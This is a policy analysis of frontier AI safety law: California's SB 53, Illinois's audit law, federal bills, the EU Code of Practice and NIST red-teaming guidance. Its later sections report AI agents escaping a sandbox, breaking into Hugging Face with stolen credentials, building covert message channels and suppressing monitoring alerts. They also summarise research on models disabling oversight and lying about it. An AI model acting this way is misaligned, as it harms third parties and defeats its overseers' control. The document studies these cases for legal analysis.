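The sociologist Lauren Edelman argued that organizations partly determine the content of the laws that govern them. She studied how employers shaped the meaning of civil rights law, and set out her theory, called legal endogeneity, most fully in *Working Law* (2016). The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but said little about what an employer had to do to comply. Personnel managers and lawyers filled the gap with antidiscrimination policies, grievance procedures and equal-opportunity offices. As these spread, judges began to treat them as evidence of compliance, often without asking whether they worked.

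Grievance procedures are her clearest example. The 1964 act did not require private employers to have them, but by 1998 they were so common that the Supreme Court let employers use them in a defense against some sexual harassment claims. In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), Edelman and four colleagues sampled 35 years of federal court opinions and found that judges increasingly deferred to such structures. Deference was most likely when plaintiffs had little clout and when judges had to rule on matters they could not observe directly.

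SB 53 fits the theory in several respects. In its findings, the legislature called the labs' existing frameworks an "industry best practice", and it then required them. A framework must explain how the company incorporates "industry-consensus best practices", so later changes in industry practice can also enter the law. A developer can also meet the transparency report requirement by putting the required information in a system card, the document that labs customarily publish with a new model.

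In Edelman's account, employers were responding to a vague statute, and courts gradually adopted their answers into law. The labs, by contrast, wrote their frameworks before any statute required them, partly in the hope that governments would copy them, and legislators openly did so within two years. California had no stricter rule in place, so it could not have mistaken the companies' paperwork for compliance with one. The governor had rejected the stricter rule proposed in SB 1047.

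Edelman also argued that such structures are often symbolic, making an organization look compliant without changing much of what it does. Anthropic's removal of its pause promise supports that reading. OpenAI's decision to halt some internal work in August 2026 counts against it, because the company accepted a real setback before it had proof that Astra had reached the Critical level.

Her theory may be most useful for predicting how courts would respond after a disaster. If victims sued a lab for negligence, the lab would point to its published framework and its record of following it. Few judges could tell whether the safeguards on a large model were adequate, and Edelman and her colleagues found that courts deferred most in that situation. A court that wanted to require more could cite another of SB 53's findings, that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion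 to the foreseeable risks.

### What Illinois adds

Illinois filled one of the gaps in California's approach by requiring outside audits of frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and it is the first state law with this requirement, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, an alert from the law firm Skadden (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but large developers do not need a framework or an audit until 2028.

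Each year, a large developer must hire an independent auditor with technical expertise in frontier model safety. The auditor examines the company's internal controls and reports whether the company has substantially complied with the act, explaining each deviation and recommending improvements. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a redacted copy with a summary and send the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

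The act requires a company to follow its own framework, so the auditor has to compare what the company promised with what it did. In the earlier example, an auditor should discover that the outside experts never tested the biological safeguards, even if no incident occurred and no employee spoke up. But the auditor does not have to decide whether the promise was strict enough, so a company that promised only "appropriate testing" could receive a clean report. Customers, investors or judges might mistake that report for a finding that the model is safe, and Edelman's work gives some reason to expect that they would.

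The developer also chooses the auditor, as companies do in financial auditing. An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient, and few firms yet have the expertise that Illinois requires. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's SI Force, a federal task force on AI, has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, which may soon give audit firms more practice.

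### Who would write a federal standard

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of a federal bill, the Great American AI Act, that started from the states' approach. It would require large developers to publish and follow their own plans for catastrophic risks, and the Secretary of Commerce could set "minimum quality standards", according to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), a document from Trahan's office. *A view from DC*, a column from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, calculated that the penalties would be much heavier than the states', at up to $1 million per violation per day.

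The draft would also have suspended state laws on AI model development for three years, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes. Supporters of a single national rule wanted to spare companies from differing state requirements. Opponents feared that Congress would replace those requirements with weaker ones.

Obernolte introduced a revised version in July as the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among the cosponsors. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office shows that this version had moved away from pure self-regulation. Companies would still write their own frameworks, but a new under secretary in the Commerce Department would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for them. Every large developer would need an annual compliance audit, as in Illinois.

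Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire an "independent verification organization", a federally licensed private body. It would assess whether the company's safeguards were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. SB 53 and SB 315 have no such test. If the organization found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the secretary could suspend the model, initially for up to 45 days. According to the summary, there would also be yearly reports on whether these organizations remain independent of the AI industry, which suggests that the sponsors saw a danger in companies choosing their own assessors.

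In a letter to Senate leaders dated 16 September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and other organizations asked that "the government, not AI companies" set binding safety standards (ARI, 2026). They cited incidents that summer in which AI models had escaped human oversight.

Anthropic was meanwhile circulating its own draft bill to legislators, and Politico published the draft on 16 October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than under existing law. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that within days the company said it would revise the draft.

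By 4 December 2026, Congress had three serious proposals before it. Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act again, this time without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer had released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Senator Adam Schiff had announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ most in who decides what counts as safe enough.

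| Law or proposal | Who writes the safety standard | Who checks | Who can block a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The company | No required outside auditor | Nobody, under this law |
| SB 315 | The company | Auditor hired by the company | Nobody, under this law |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Mainly the company; no binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organizations | Federal government |
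| MONITOR Act | In effect the regulator, through its conditions for approval | Independent verification organizations | Federal government, by refusing approval |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Federal government | Government evaluators inside the companies | Secretary of Commerce |

The revised FRONTIER Act is closest to the state laws. Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three. It would add a government power to stop a model in an emergency, but companies would otherwise still decide how safe their models had to be.

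The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. OpenAI openly advocated such a licensing system in 2023, according to CSIS. It would restore, in a different form, the element that state legislators left out. Under a responsible scaling policy, a lab may proceed until its own test results require it to stop, whereas licensing would require someone outside the lab to agree before a model is released.

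The SAFE AI Act draft departs furthest from self-written frameworks. Jacobs complained in a press release from her office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), that at present "the companies write their own rules". Her bill would require models to meet government standards, and government staff would test them before release and before internal use. Companies would still have to have frameworks, but following their own framework would no longer be enough to satisfy the law.

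Hashim and colleagues explain that the draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's civilian testing body, make companies "specify" limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow and then keep to them. In their reading, the Center could use this power, together with a power to require human oversight, to ban fully automated AI research. The verb "specify" suggests that companies might still propose the limits, as they do with their thresholds now, but a regulator that can demand a limit could presumably reject one it thought too loose.

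The SAFE AI Act draft is the only one of the three with formal sponsors from both parties, and only one of them is a Republican. Most of its requirements would take effect 18 months after enactment, so even if Congress had passed it in December 2026, the companies' own frameworks would have remained the main standard until mid-2028.

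## "Catastrophic risk" and "systemic risk": which harms the definitions include

The safety frameworks that SB 53 requires need only address "catastrophic risk". The law's duties to assess risks and report incidents also depend largely on that term, so a developer can comply fully while ignoring any danger outside its definition. In the EU, the heaviest duties for general-purpose models depend on "systemic risk", which the AI Act defines much more broadly.

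### California's definition, clause by clause

The definition in the text that AGORA reproduces begins with a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will "materially contribute" to serious harm. The model does not have to be the main cause. The definition covers developing, storing and using a model as well as releasing it, so it can apply to a model that the developer never releases.

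The harm must be the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. Deaths and serious injuries count together, so 30 deaths and 21 serious injuries would be enough. An earlier version of the bill required more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to a California Assembly analysis. "Property" includes intangible property, which could cover destroyed data. Late in the process, legislators exempted falls in the value of a company's shares.

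All of this harm must arise from "a single incident", a term the statute does not define. If a model helped one group carry out six poison attacks in a year, killing ten people each time, a court might treat the attacks as six incidents, each below the threshold. Without the single-incident condition, almost any product with enough users would eventually pass the thresholds, as cars do every day.

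The harm must also come about in one of three ways:

- The model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon.
- The model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

This list treats weapons and cyberattacks differently. The definition covers a terrorist who uses a model to make a nerve agent, because the model only has to help a human. It probably doesn't cover a criminal who uses a model to shut down a power grid and supervises each step, even if the damage passes $1 billion. It also doesn't cover expert help with a conventional bomb. Because of the phrase "if a human did it", courts don't have to decide whether a model can commit a crime. But murder depends on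 the killer's state of mind, so they would still have to decide what to treat as the model's intention.

The definition excludes three kinds of risk. The first is risk from information already public in substantially similar form, such as a recipe in a chemistry textbook. The public source must be something "other than a foundation model", so a company cannot excuse its model by showing that a competitor's chatbot gives the same information. The second is risk from lawful activity of the federal government, which would cover most military uses. The third is harm from a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

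### "Critical harm" in the earlier bills

California's vetoed SB 1047 and New York's original RAISE Act used "critical harm" for the same purpose, but their definitions differed from SB 53's in several ways.

| | SB 1047, final version (2024) | RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casualties | "Mass casualties", with no number | 100 or more dead or seriously injured | More than 50 dead or seriously injured |
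| Damage | At least $500 million, except for CBRN weapons | At least $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
| Single incident required | No; includes a series of cyberattacks | Not stated | Yes |
| Cyberattack directed by people | Yes, if the model gives precise instructions for attacking critical infrastructure | No separate category | No |
| Crimes by a model acting alone | Crimes requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence | Crimes requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence | Cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft |
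| Evading control | No separate category | No separate category | Yes |
| Other harms of similar gravity | Yes | No | No |

SB 1047's last category would have let courts include dangers that nobody had thought of in 2024, but it would also have made the law less predictable for developers. The RAISE Act had no such category. It also protected developers when another person caused the harm, unless the developer's conduct was a substantial factor, the other person's act was reasonably foreseeable, and better design or security could have prevented or reduced the harm.

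Both bills used "critical harm" to decide when a developer had to keep a model off the market, and such a ban needs a narrow trigger. SB 53 mainly requires documents and reports, so its definition could have been wider. SB 53 does lower the casualty figure, but it also drops the open-ended category and the human-directed cyberattack. Dropping them gives companies a clearer idea of what they must write about.

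### A deceptive model as a legal event

SB 53 also defines a "critical safety incident", which a developer must report to the Office of Emergency Services. Three kinds of incident require actual harm. Two of them are tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and loss of control of a model, each of which counts if it causes death or bodily injury to even one person. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized.

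The other kind occurs when a frontier model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, even if no one is injured. The deception must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

This idea came from AI safety research. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, described "deceptive alignment", in which a model with the wrong goal behaves well during training so that its developers will not change that goal. The concern was mostly theoretical for several years. In December 2024, the safety organization Apollo Research published *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, which reported experiments on leading models. The researchers gave each model a goal and let it discover that its developers wanted something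 else. Some models switched off what they took to be an oversight mechanism, and one usually denied having done so when questioned.

California's legislators changed the research concept of deception in two ways. Researchers want to know why a model deceives, and in particular whether it has a hidden goal, but under the statute only the model's behavior and the risk it showed matter. The statute also excludes experiments like Apollo's. If labs had to report to the state every time a test found deception, they would have a reason to run fewer tests.

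Labs can still disagree about what counts as a "deceptive technique". Sending a monitor a false log clearly does, but a model can also subvert a monitor by finding an unguarded route around it, which doesn't necessarily deceive anyone.

### The European definition

Article 3 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, defines "systemic risk" as a risk that is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models and can spread at scale through the companies and products that rely on them. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or foreseeable negative effects on "public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, or the society ...". The definition doesn't set a minimum number of casualties, require the harm to come from a single incident, or list the ways harm could occur. Providers whose models pass the Act's compute threshold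 must normally assess and reduce these risks.

Recital 110 of the Act gives examples of systemic risks. Several also appear in the labs' lists of dangerous capabilities: help with CBRN weapons, offensive cyber abilities, loss of control and models that copy themselves. The recital also lists harmful bias and discrimination, disinformation and threats to privacy. The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 was a precedent for this breadth. It requires the largest online platforms to assess "systemic risks" to fundamental rights, elections and public health, among other things.

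However, the words "specific to the high-impact capabilities" limit the definition. A small, old model can be as biased as a leading one, so a provider could argue that bias is harmful but not a systemic risk under the Act. The Act does not settle the question, so it had to be settled in the Code of Practice.

### Where discrimination stood in each draft of the Code

The European AI Office opened the drafting on 30 September 2024, with nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and governments. Independent experts chaired the working groups. On systemic risk, Matthias Samwald of the Medical University of Vienna led the group on risk assessment, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led the one on technical safeguards, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, led the one on governance. The vice-chairs included Markus Anderljung, first author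 of the 2023 paper on frontier regulation, and Marta Ziosi, a co-author of the Carnegie Endowment's 2026 report on SB 53.

The group published three drafts before the final text.

| Version | Risks that every signatory must assess | Other risks | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, 14 November 2024 | Cyber offence; CBRN; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; large-scale discrimination | Any others the company identifies | Mandatory |
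| Second draft, 19 December 2024 | Cyber offence; CBRN; loss of human oversight; large-scale harmful manipulation; large-scale illegal discrimination | Any others the company identifies | Mandatory |
| Third draft, 11 March 2025 | CBRN; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation | A list for "potential consideration" | Optional |
| Final code, 10 July 2025 | CBRN; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation | Company must consider risks to health, safety, security, fundamental rights and society, then decide which are systemic | Company must consider it, but need not find it systemic |

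The first two drafts of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice required signatories to assess whether their models could cause large-scale discrimination. The third draft, published in March 2025, made considering this risk optional.

Civil society groups objected at once. The Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights organization, criticized the draft for making the assessment of risks to fundamental rights optional. Reporters Without Borders left the process, saying the draft did too little to protect access to reliable information. Later that month, several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. They said that using a code of practice to narrow what legislators had agreed in the Act was "dangerous, undemocratic".

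The labs mostly complained that the code was too demanding. In February 2025 Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, called its requirements unworkable, and Google's Kent Walker called it a step in the wrong direction. Meta refused to sign the final version, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Google signed, as did OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and the French lab Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

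Companies also had better access to the chairs than their critics did. Model providers attended separate workshops with the chairs, while most other participants relied on written comments and large online meetings. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, described this arrangement in *Coded for Privileged Access* (April 2025) and blamed it for weakening the code. Their evidence of unequal access is convincing, but it is harder to show that this access moved discrimination to the optional list, since the chairs could have reached that result from the Act's own wording. The chairs also had a practical reason to consult the labs separately, because the labs would have to carry out the measures and knew most about how their models worked.

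The legal argument for taking discrimination off the mandatory list is reasonable but incomplete. If discrimination does not depend on high-impact capabilities, it is not a systemic risk. But Recital 110 names discrimination among the risks to consider. Manipulation also stayed on the list, even though less capable models can produce manipulative propaganda too. A better defense is that the risk from manipulation grows as models become more persuasive, whereas a more capable model is not obviously more biased. But employers are likely to trust a more capable model with more decisions, so the same bias could affect many more people.

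The final code partly addressed the critics' objections. A signatory must now consider risks to fundamental rights, including non-discrimination, in a structured process for identifying systemic risks. It may still conclude that discrimination is not a systemic risk, but it must treat the four risks that the code specifies as systemic.

### Forty deaths and a million job applicants

Suppose someone uses a model's expert advice to make a chemical weapon that kills 40 people and seriously injures a few others. In California, the developer should have planned for this risk, because such a weapon could foreseeably have killed more than 50 people. But the developer may not have to report the attack, because the harm is too small to count as a catastrophic risk that came to pass, and nobody stole the model or lost control of it. If the same 40 people had died because the model escaped its developer's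 control, the developer would have to report the incident.

SB 1047 might have covered the attack, depending on whether a court considered 40 deaths "mass casualties", but the original RAISE Act would not have. In the EU, a provider of a model with systemic risk must report "serious incidents", which can include a single death that the model led to, even indirectly.

Suppose that thousands of employers screen candidates with a general-purpose model that unfairly marks down a million applicants because of their ethnicity. If 25,000 of them lose jobs paying $50,000 a year, the lost wages come to $1.25 billion in the first year, which is above California's threshold. SB 53 would still not cover these losses, even if wages counted as a form of property, because they come from many separate decisions and from none of the listed routes. Discrimination law might help the applicants.

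In the EU, the case fits the fundamental-rights part of the definition, and the harm spreads from one model through many companies. The provider's best defense would be that the bias is unrelated to the model's high-impact capabilities. The first two drafts of the Code would have required signatories to assess the risk anyway. The final Code requires them to consider it but then lets them set it aside. The Act's separate rules for high-risk systems also apply to employers' use of such software.

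### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 an incident tested the Californian definitions. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models escaped from a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only link to the outside was a service for fetching software. They found an unknown flaw in that service, moved through OpenAI's research network to a machine with internet access, and concluded that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, might be storing the answers to their test. They broke into Hugging Face with stolen credentials, among other methods.

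The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. OpenAI learned of it from Hugging Face days later.

California said the OpenAI breach did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). This is clearly correct for most of the definition. OpenAI had lost control of its models, but nobody is known to have died or been injured, and no account of the breach puts the damage anywhere near $1 billion.

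The clause on deception is less clear. The law excludes only evaluations designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI's was designed to measure hacking, so KQED goes too far in writing that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The state could therefore have asked whether the agents used "deceptive techniques" against OpenAI. There is some evidence that they did. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes a lawsuit alleging that agents turned the software service into a covert message board, and built another after OpenAI took the first offline. Even so, the state would have had to show that this behavior materially increased the risk of mass casualties or a billion-dollar loss.

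A later episode fits the clause better. In early October, OpenAI disclosed that agents it was using internally had suppressed monitoring alerts and disabled monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Suppressing an alert is closer to deceiving a developer than exploiting a software flaw is, and the agents were in ordinary use, not in an evaluation. If OpenAI reported the episode to the state, the public might not know, because such reports are exempt from California's public records law. The state's first anonymized summary is due from January 2027.

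The gap in the reporting rule was partly deliberate. Late amendments to SB 53 limited some kinds of critical safety incident to "those that actually result in harm", according to the California Assembly analysis. SB 1047, by contrast, would have required a report within 72 hours of any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm in certain ways, including a model autonomously doing something no user had requested. That bill would probably have covered the breach. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, thinks Governor Newsom should have accepted SB 1047, Pho reports, although Wiener also told KQED that SB 53 is still a strong law.

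### What the lawsuits cite

Two lawsuits followed the breach, and neither rests mainly on SB 53. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI on 29 September, and *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reported the case the same day. The main claim, according to Bot Mutiny, is that OpenAI violated an older California law against computer hacking. The complaint also cites a new California law on AI, section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, which stops a defendant from arguing that an AI "autonomously caused the harm". This may be why people have linked the case to SB 53. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

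Attorney General Rob Bonta, the official who can seek penalties under SB 53, sued OpenAI on 16 November. The complaint's cover page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". These allegations resemble violations of SB 53's rules against misleading the public and breaking a published framework. The act requires a large developer's framework to cover the risk of a model getting around oversight during internal use.

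Bonta may have had good reasons to rely on the older laws. To use SB 53's ban on misleading statements, the state would have to connect OpenAI's promises to catastrophic risk, which the law defines using casualty and damage thresholds. A public nuisance claim has no such requirement. The state is also asking the court to order changes at OpenAI and take away any profits from the practices it objects to, while SB 53's penalty is at most $1 million per violation. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has found.

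OpenAI had itself proposed closing part of the gap. On 21 August it asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company suggested defining a serious incident as one in which a model's behavior could get past another organization's security and expose its confidential data. This definition would cover the Hugging Face breach without requiring anyone to be hurt. It would not cover agents that attacked only OpenAI's own systems, as the state's complaint alleges some did. OpenAI addressed that danger separately by asking for stronger cybersecurity rules throughout development.

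Nathan Calvin of Encode, which a California Legislature analysis lists as a sponsor of SB 53, welcomed OpenAI's request. Calvin wrote that many policymakers are still surprised that a model can be dangerous before its release. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) suggested that the change could also help OpenAI keep its lead by creating an obstacle for competitors. Hugging Face's chief executive had asked for mandatory disclosure of such hacks 18 days before OpenAI did, but OpenAI was the one to offer the state a definition.

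## Lab vocabulary in technical standards

California's SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to describe how the company approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The act does not name any standard, so whoever writes the standards supplies part of the law's content. The duty is light because a company has to describe its approach but does not have to adopt any particular standard.

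Standards can enter California's law in two other ways. When the Department of Technology reviews the definition of "frontier model" each year, it must take account of "widely accepted national and international standards", including any similar thresholds they contain. The Office of Emergency Services may also designate a federal guidance document on incident reporting if the document's standards are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer that opted to follow the document would satisfy the state's reporting rules by complying with it but would break state law by departing from it, so voluntary federal guidance could become enforceable in California.

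### Red teaming, from war games to an executive order

The meaning of "red teaming" changed several times before the term reached a standards body. During the Cold War, American military planners ran war games in which a red team played the Soviet side to expose weaknesses in a plan. Computer security specialists later used the term for people who attack an organization's network with its permission, imitating an opponent to test working defenses rather than a plan.

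AI labs used "red teaming" more loosely. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), DeepMind researchers had one model write questions that might provoke offensive replies from another. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (also 2022), Anthropic paid members of the public to try to get bad outputs from its models, and collected almost 39,000 attempts. These testers looked for nearly any kind of bad output, from insults to advice on committing crimes, and did not have to imitate a particular attacker.

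President Biden's Executive Order 14110 broadened the meaning further. The Federal Register text defines AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Dedicated teams using adversarial methods do this "most often", so adversarial testing is usual but not required. The flaws include discriminatory outputs and "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors". An engineer who checks whether a lending model treats two ethnic groups alike could arguably be red teaming under this definition.

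The order told the Commerce Department to write guidelines to help developers carry out such tests. The work went to the department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose technical guidance is mostly voluntary, and to the AI Safety Institute within NIST. The first draft of the resulting guide, NIST AI 800-1, was the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024). It copies the order's definition into its glossary, but its instructions are much narrower. Under the draft, red teams should find out whether "threat actors could bypass model and system safeguards". Developers should compare the team's expertise, time and resources with those of a real attacker, and allow for any gap. For example, if two chemists fail to get around a model's safeguards in a week, that is weak evidence that a group with a year would also fail.

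| Setting | What the red team tests | Does it imitate an opponent? |
|---|---|---|
| War games | A military plan | Yes |
| Computer security | An organization's defenses | Yes |
| AI labs, from 2022 | A model's outputs | Not always |
| Executive Order 14110, 2023 | An AI system, for flaws of any kind | Usually |
| NIST AI 800-1, 2024 | A model's safeguards against misuse | Yes |

The draft also keeps the computer security meaning of "red team" when it suggests using "cybersecurity red teams" to test how hard a model would be to steal. The guide does not cover bias and discrimination, so the part of the definition about discriminatory outputs has no practical effect there.

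The U.S. AI Safety Institute weakened its advice on who should test models between drafts of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. In the first draft, from July 2024, it told developers to rely on outside experts who were "meaningfully independent from the model developer". In the second draft, from 2025, it lists independence as one of several factors to consider when choosing a team. A company that says it red-teamed a model in line with the second draft may have relied largely on its own staff.

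### The lab terms in NIST AI 800-1

The first draft of the guide borrowed from the labs. Where it asks developers to list ways criminals or hostile states might misuse a model, an endnote cites the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Magic, a start-up that builds AI for programming. The second draft no longer cites the four policies there and refers developers to NIST's own publications for planning, but it still cites Anthropic's policy in its notes on chemical and biological risks.

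| First draft, July 2024 | Likely source | Second draft, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Dual-use foundation model | Executive Order 14110 | Kept |
| Capability of concern | Close to the labs' "dangerous capability", but limited to misuse | Dropped from the glossary |
| Risk threshold | Risk management, and research on frontier AI | Replaced by "risk tolerance" |
| Halting development | Lab policies | Kept, for models at risk of theft |
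| Threat profile | Computer security | Kept |
| Margin of safety | Engineering | Kept, and added to the glossary |
| Not used | Research on open models | "Marginal risk" added |

The second draft of the guide uses fewer of the labs' words than the first, but its structure is closer to their method. Under the first draft, a developer would identify a level of misuse risk it considered unacceptable and set a threshold for each threat. Campos had complained that responsible scaling policies left out this step, although the draft still let companies choose the level. Under the second draft, the developer instead matches the model's expected capabilities to "appropriate risk mitigations", which is the basic design of a responsible scaling policy.

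The second draft also applies only to marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what already exists. Developers are to compare a new model with the tools attackers already have, "such as existing models", so the baseline moves as new models are released. OpenAI and Anthropic avoid a moving baseline in some of their own thresholds, and SB 53 rules one out for information available from other foundation models.

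More than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society commented on the first draft, according to NIST. The AI Alliance, a coalition launched by IBM and Meta, says NIST adopted many of its recommendations. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, by Schuett, Williams, Markus Anderljung and others, gave comments on behalf of the Centre for the Governance of AI. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, was less satisfied with the revision. Its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) requested five changes, starting with risk thresholds.

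The institute released the second draft on 15 January 2025. Five days later, President Trump revoked the order behind it, which was also the source of the guide's definitions of red-teaming and dual-use foundation models. In June 2025 the administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. An update to Werner's *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (2024), on the website of the auditing firm BABL AI, describes the guide as still active in August 2025. The Center does not appear to have issued a final version since.

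### The Frontier Model Forum's reports

The labs also write their own guidance. In October 2023, the Frontier Model Forum published a short paper that defined red teaming as a structured process for probing AI systems for harmful capabilities, outputs and threats to infrastructure. The Biden order, which described red teaming as a "structured testing effort", came out within days. The two texts appeared too close together to suggest that either copied the other, but their similar definitions show that officials and labs were using the term in much the same way.

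In 2025 the Forum began a series of technical reports on putting safety frameworks into practice. They cover how to choose risk categories and thresholds and assess a model's capabilities, and which safeguards to apply. The reports describe its members' practices and use the labs' vocabulary throughout.

SB 53 does not mention the Forum, and none of the 111 endnotes in NIST's second draft cites it, though most of the Forum's technical reports came out after that draft. The reports may still affect the law through its phrase "industry-consensus best practices", since a document the leading labs agree on is an obvious example. A lab could help write a Forum report, then cite it in its own framework to address one of the statute's ten topics without using anything written outside the industry. The other members would have to agree to the text, which provides some check on a single company but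 none on the group.

### Europe's older vocabulary

CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organizations, set up a joint AI committee, JTC 21, in 2021. It is writing the harmonised standards for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medicine. The committee has had little need for words like "frontier", because the rules for the most capable general-purpose models went into the Code of Practice instead.

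iTeh Standards' *CEN/CLC/JTC 21* reproduces the committee's scope, which includes considering standards from ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that CEN and CENELEC had published 11 documents on AI by mid-2025, most of them adopted from ISO and IEC. They include the basic terminology standard, ISO/IEC 22989, which dates from 2022, before the 2023 papers gave "frontier model" its regulatory meaning.

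The main dispute over vocabulary in JTC 21 was about a much older word, "risk". ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets out how an organization should manage its AI work, much as other ISO standards do for quality or information security. ISO generally defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organization's objectives, while the AI Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with the severity of that harm.

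Suppose a hiring tool unfairly rejects disabled applicants, who rarely find out and almost never sue. A company that considered only its own objectives could rate the risk as low. The Act would require it to consider the harm to the applicants, which is serious even if no one sues.

American technology companies pushed to use 42001 as the Act's standard for quality management, according to an unnamed expert quoted in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025). A Microsoft employee who had edited the standard at ISO and IEC was also JTC 21's editor for the topic. Other experts objected, and the committee agreed to go through 42001 line by line and depart from it where necessary. The argument delayed the work by more than a year.

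The European Commission later ruled that 42001 was unsuitable for this purpose, citing "foundational differences" in how the standard and the Act treat risk. The Commission noticed that the imported definition would change what the law protected, and could reject it because it reviews harmonised standards before they take legal effect. California's law has no similar review for "industry-consensus best practices".

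### Who sits on JTC 21

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, tried to find out who was writing these standards. CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of the members of the committee, JTC 21, and their code of conduct restricts participants from identifying one another. The group searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned JTC 21, then added others linked to the committee by colleagues' posts or conference profiles.

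Corporate Europe Observatory identified 143 people, of whom 54 (38%) worked for corporations and 24 for consultancies. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society. Corporations and consultancies together make up 55%, so industry has a majority only if consultants are counted as part of it. The group argues that counting them is reasonable because consultants do not have to disclose their clients, but some of those clients may be public bodies.

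The list is also incomplete, as the group acknowledges, since the Commission said there were more than 200 experts. If there were exactly 200, and the group correctly classified everyone it found, corporations and consultancies could have made up 39% to 68% of the committee.

A survey by the committee's own task group on inclusiveness, launched in March 2025, had a different result. According to the European Commission, it found that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the experts. The two findings may conflict less than they seem to, because some of the people whom the campaigners counted as consultants might have described themselves as independent. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because the results are on a platform that requires a login.

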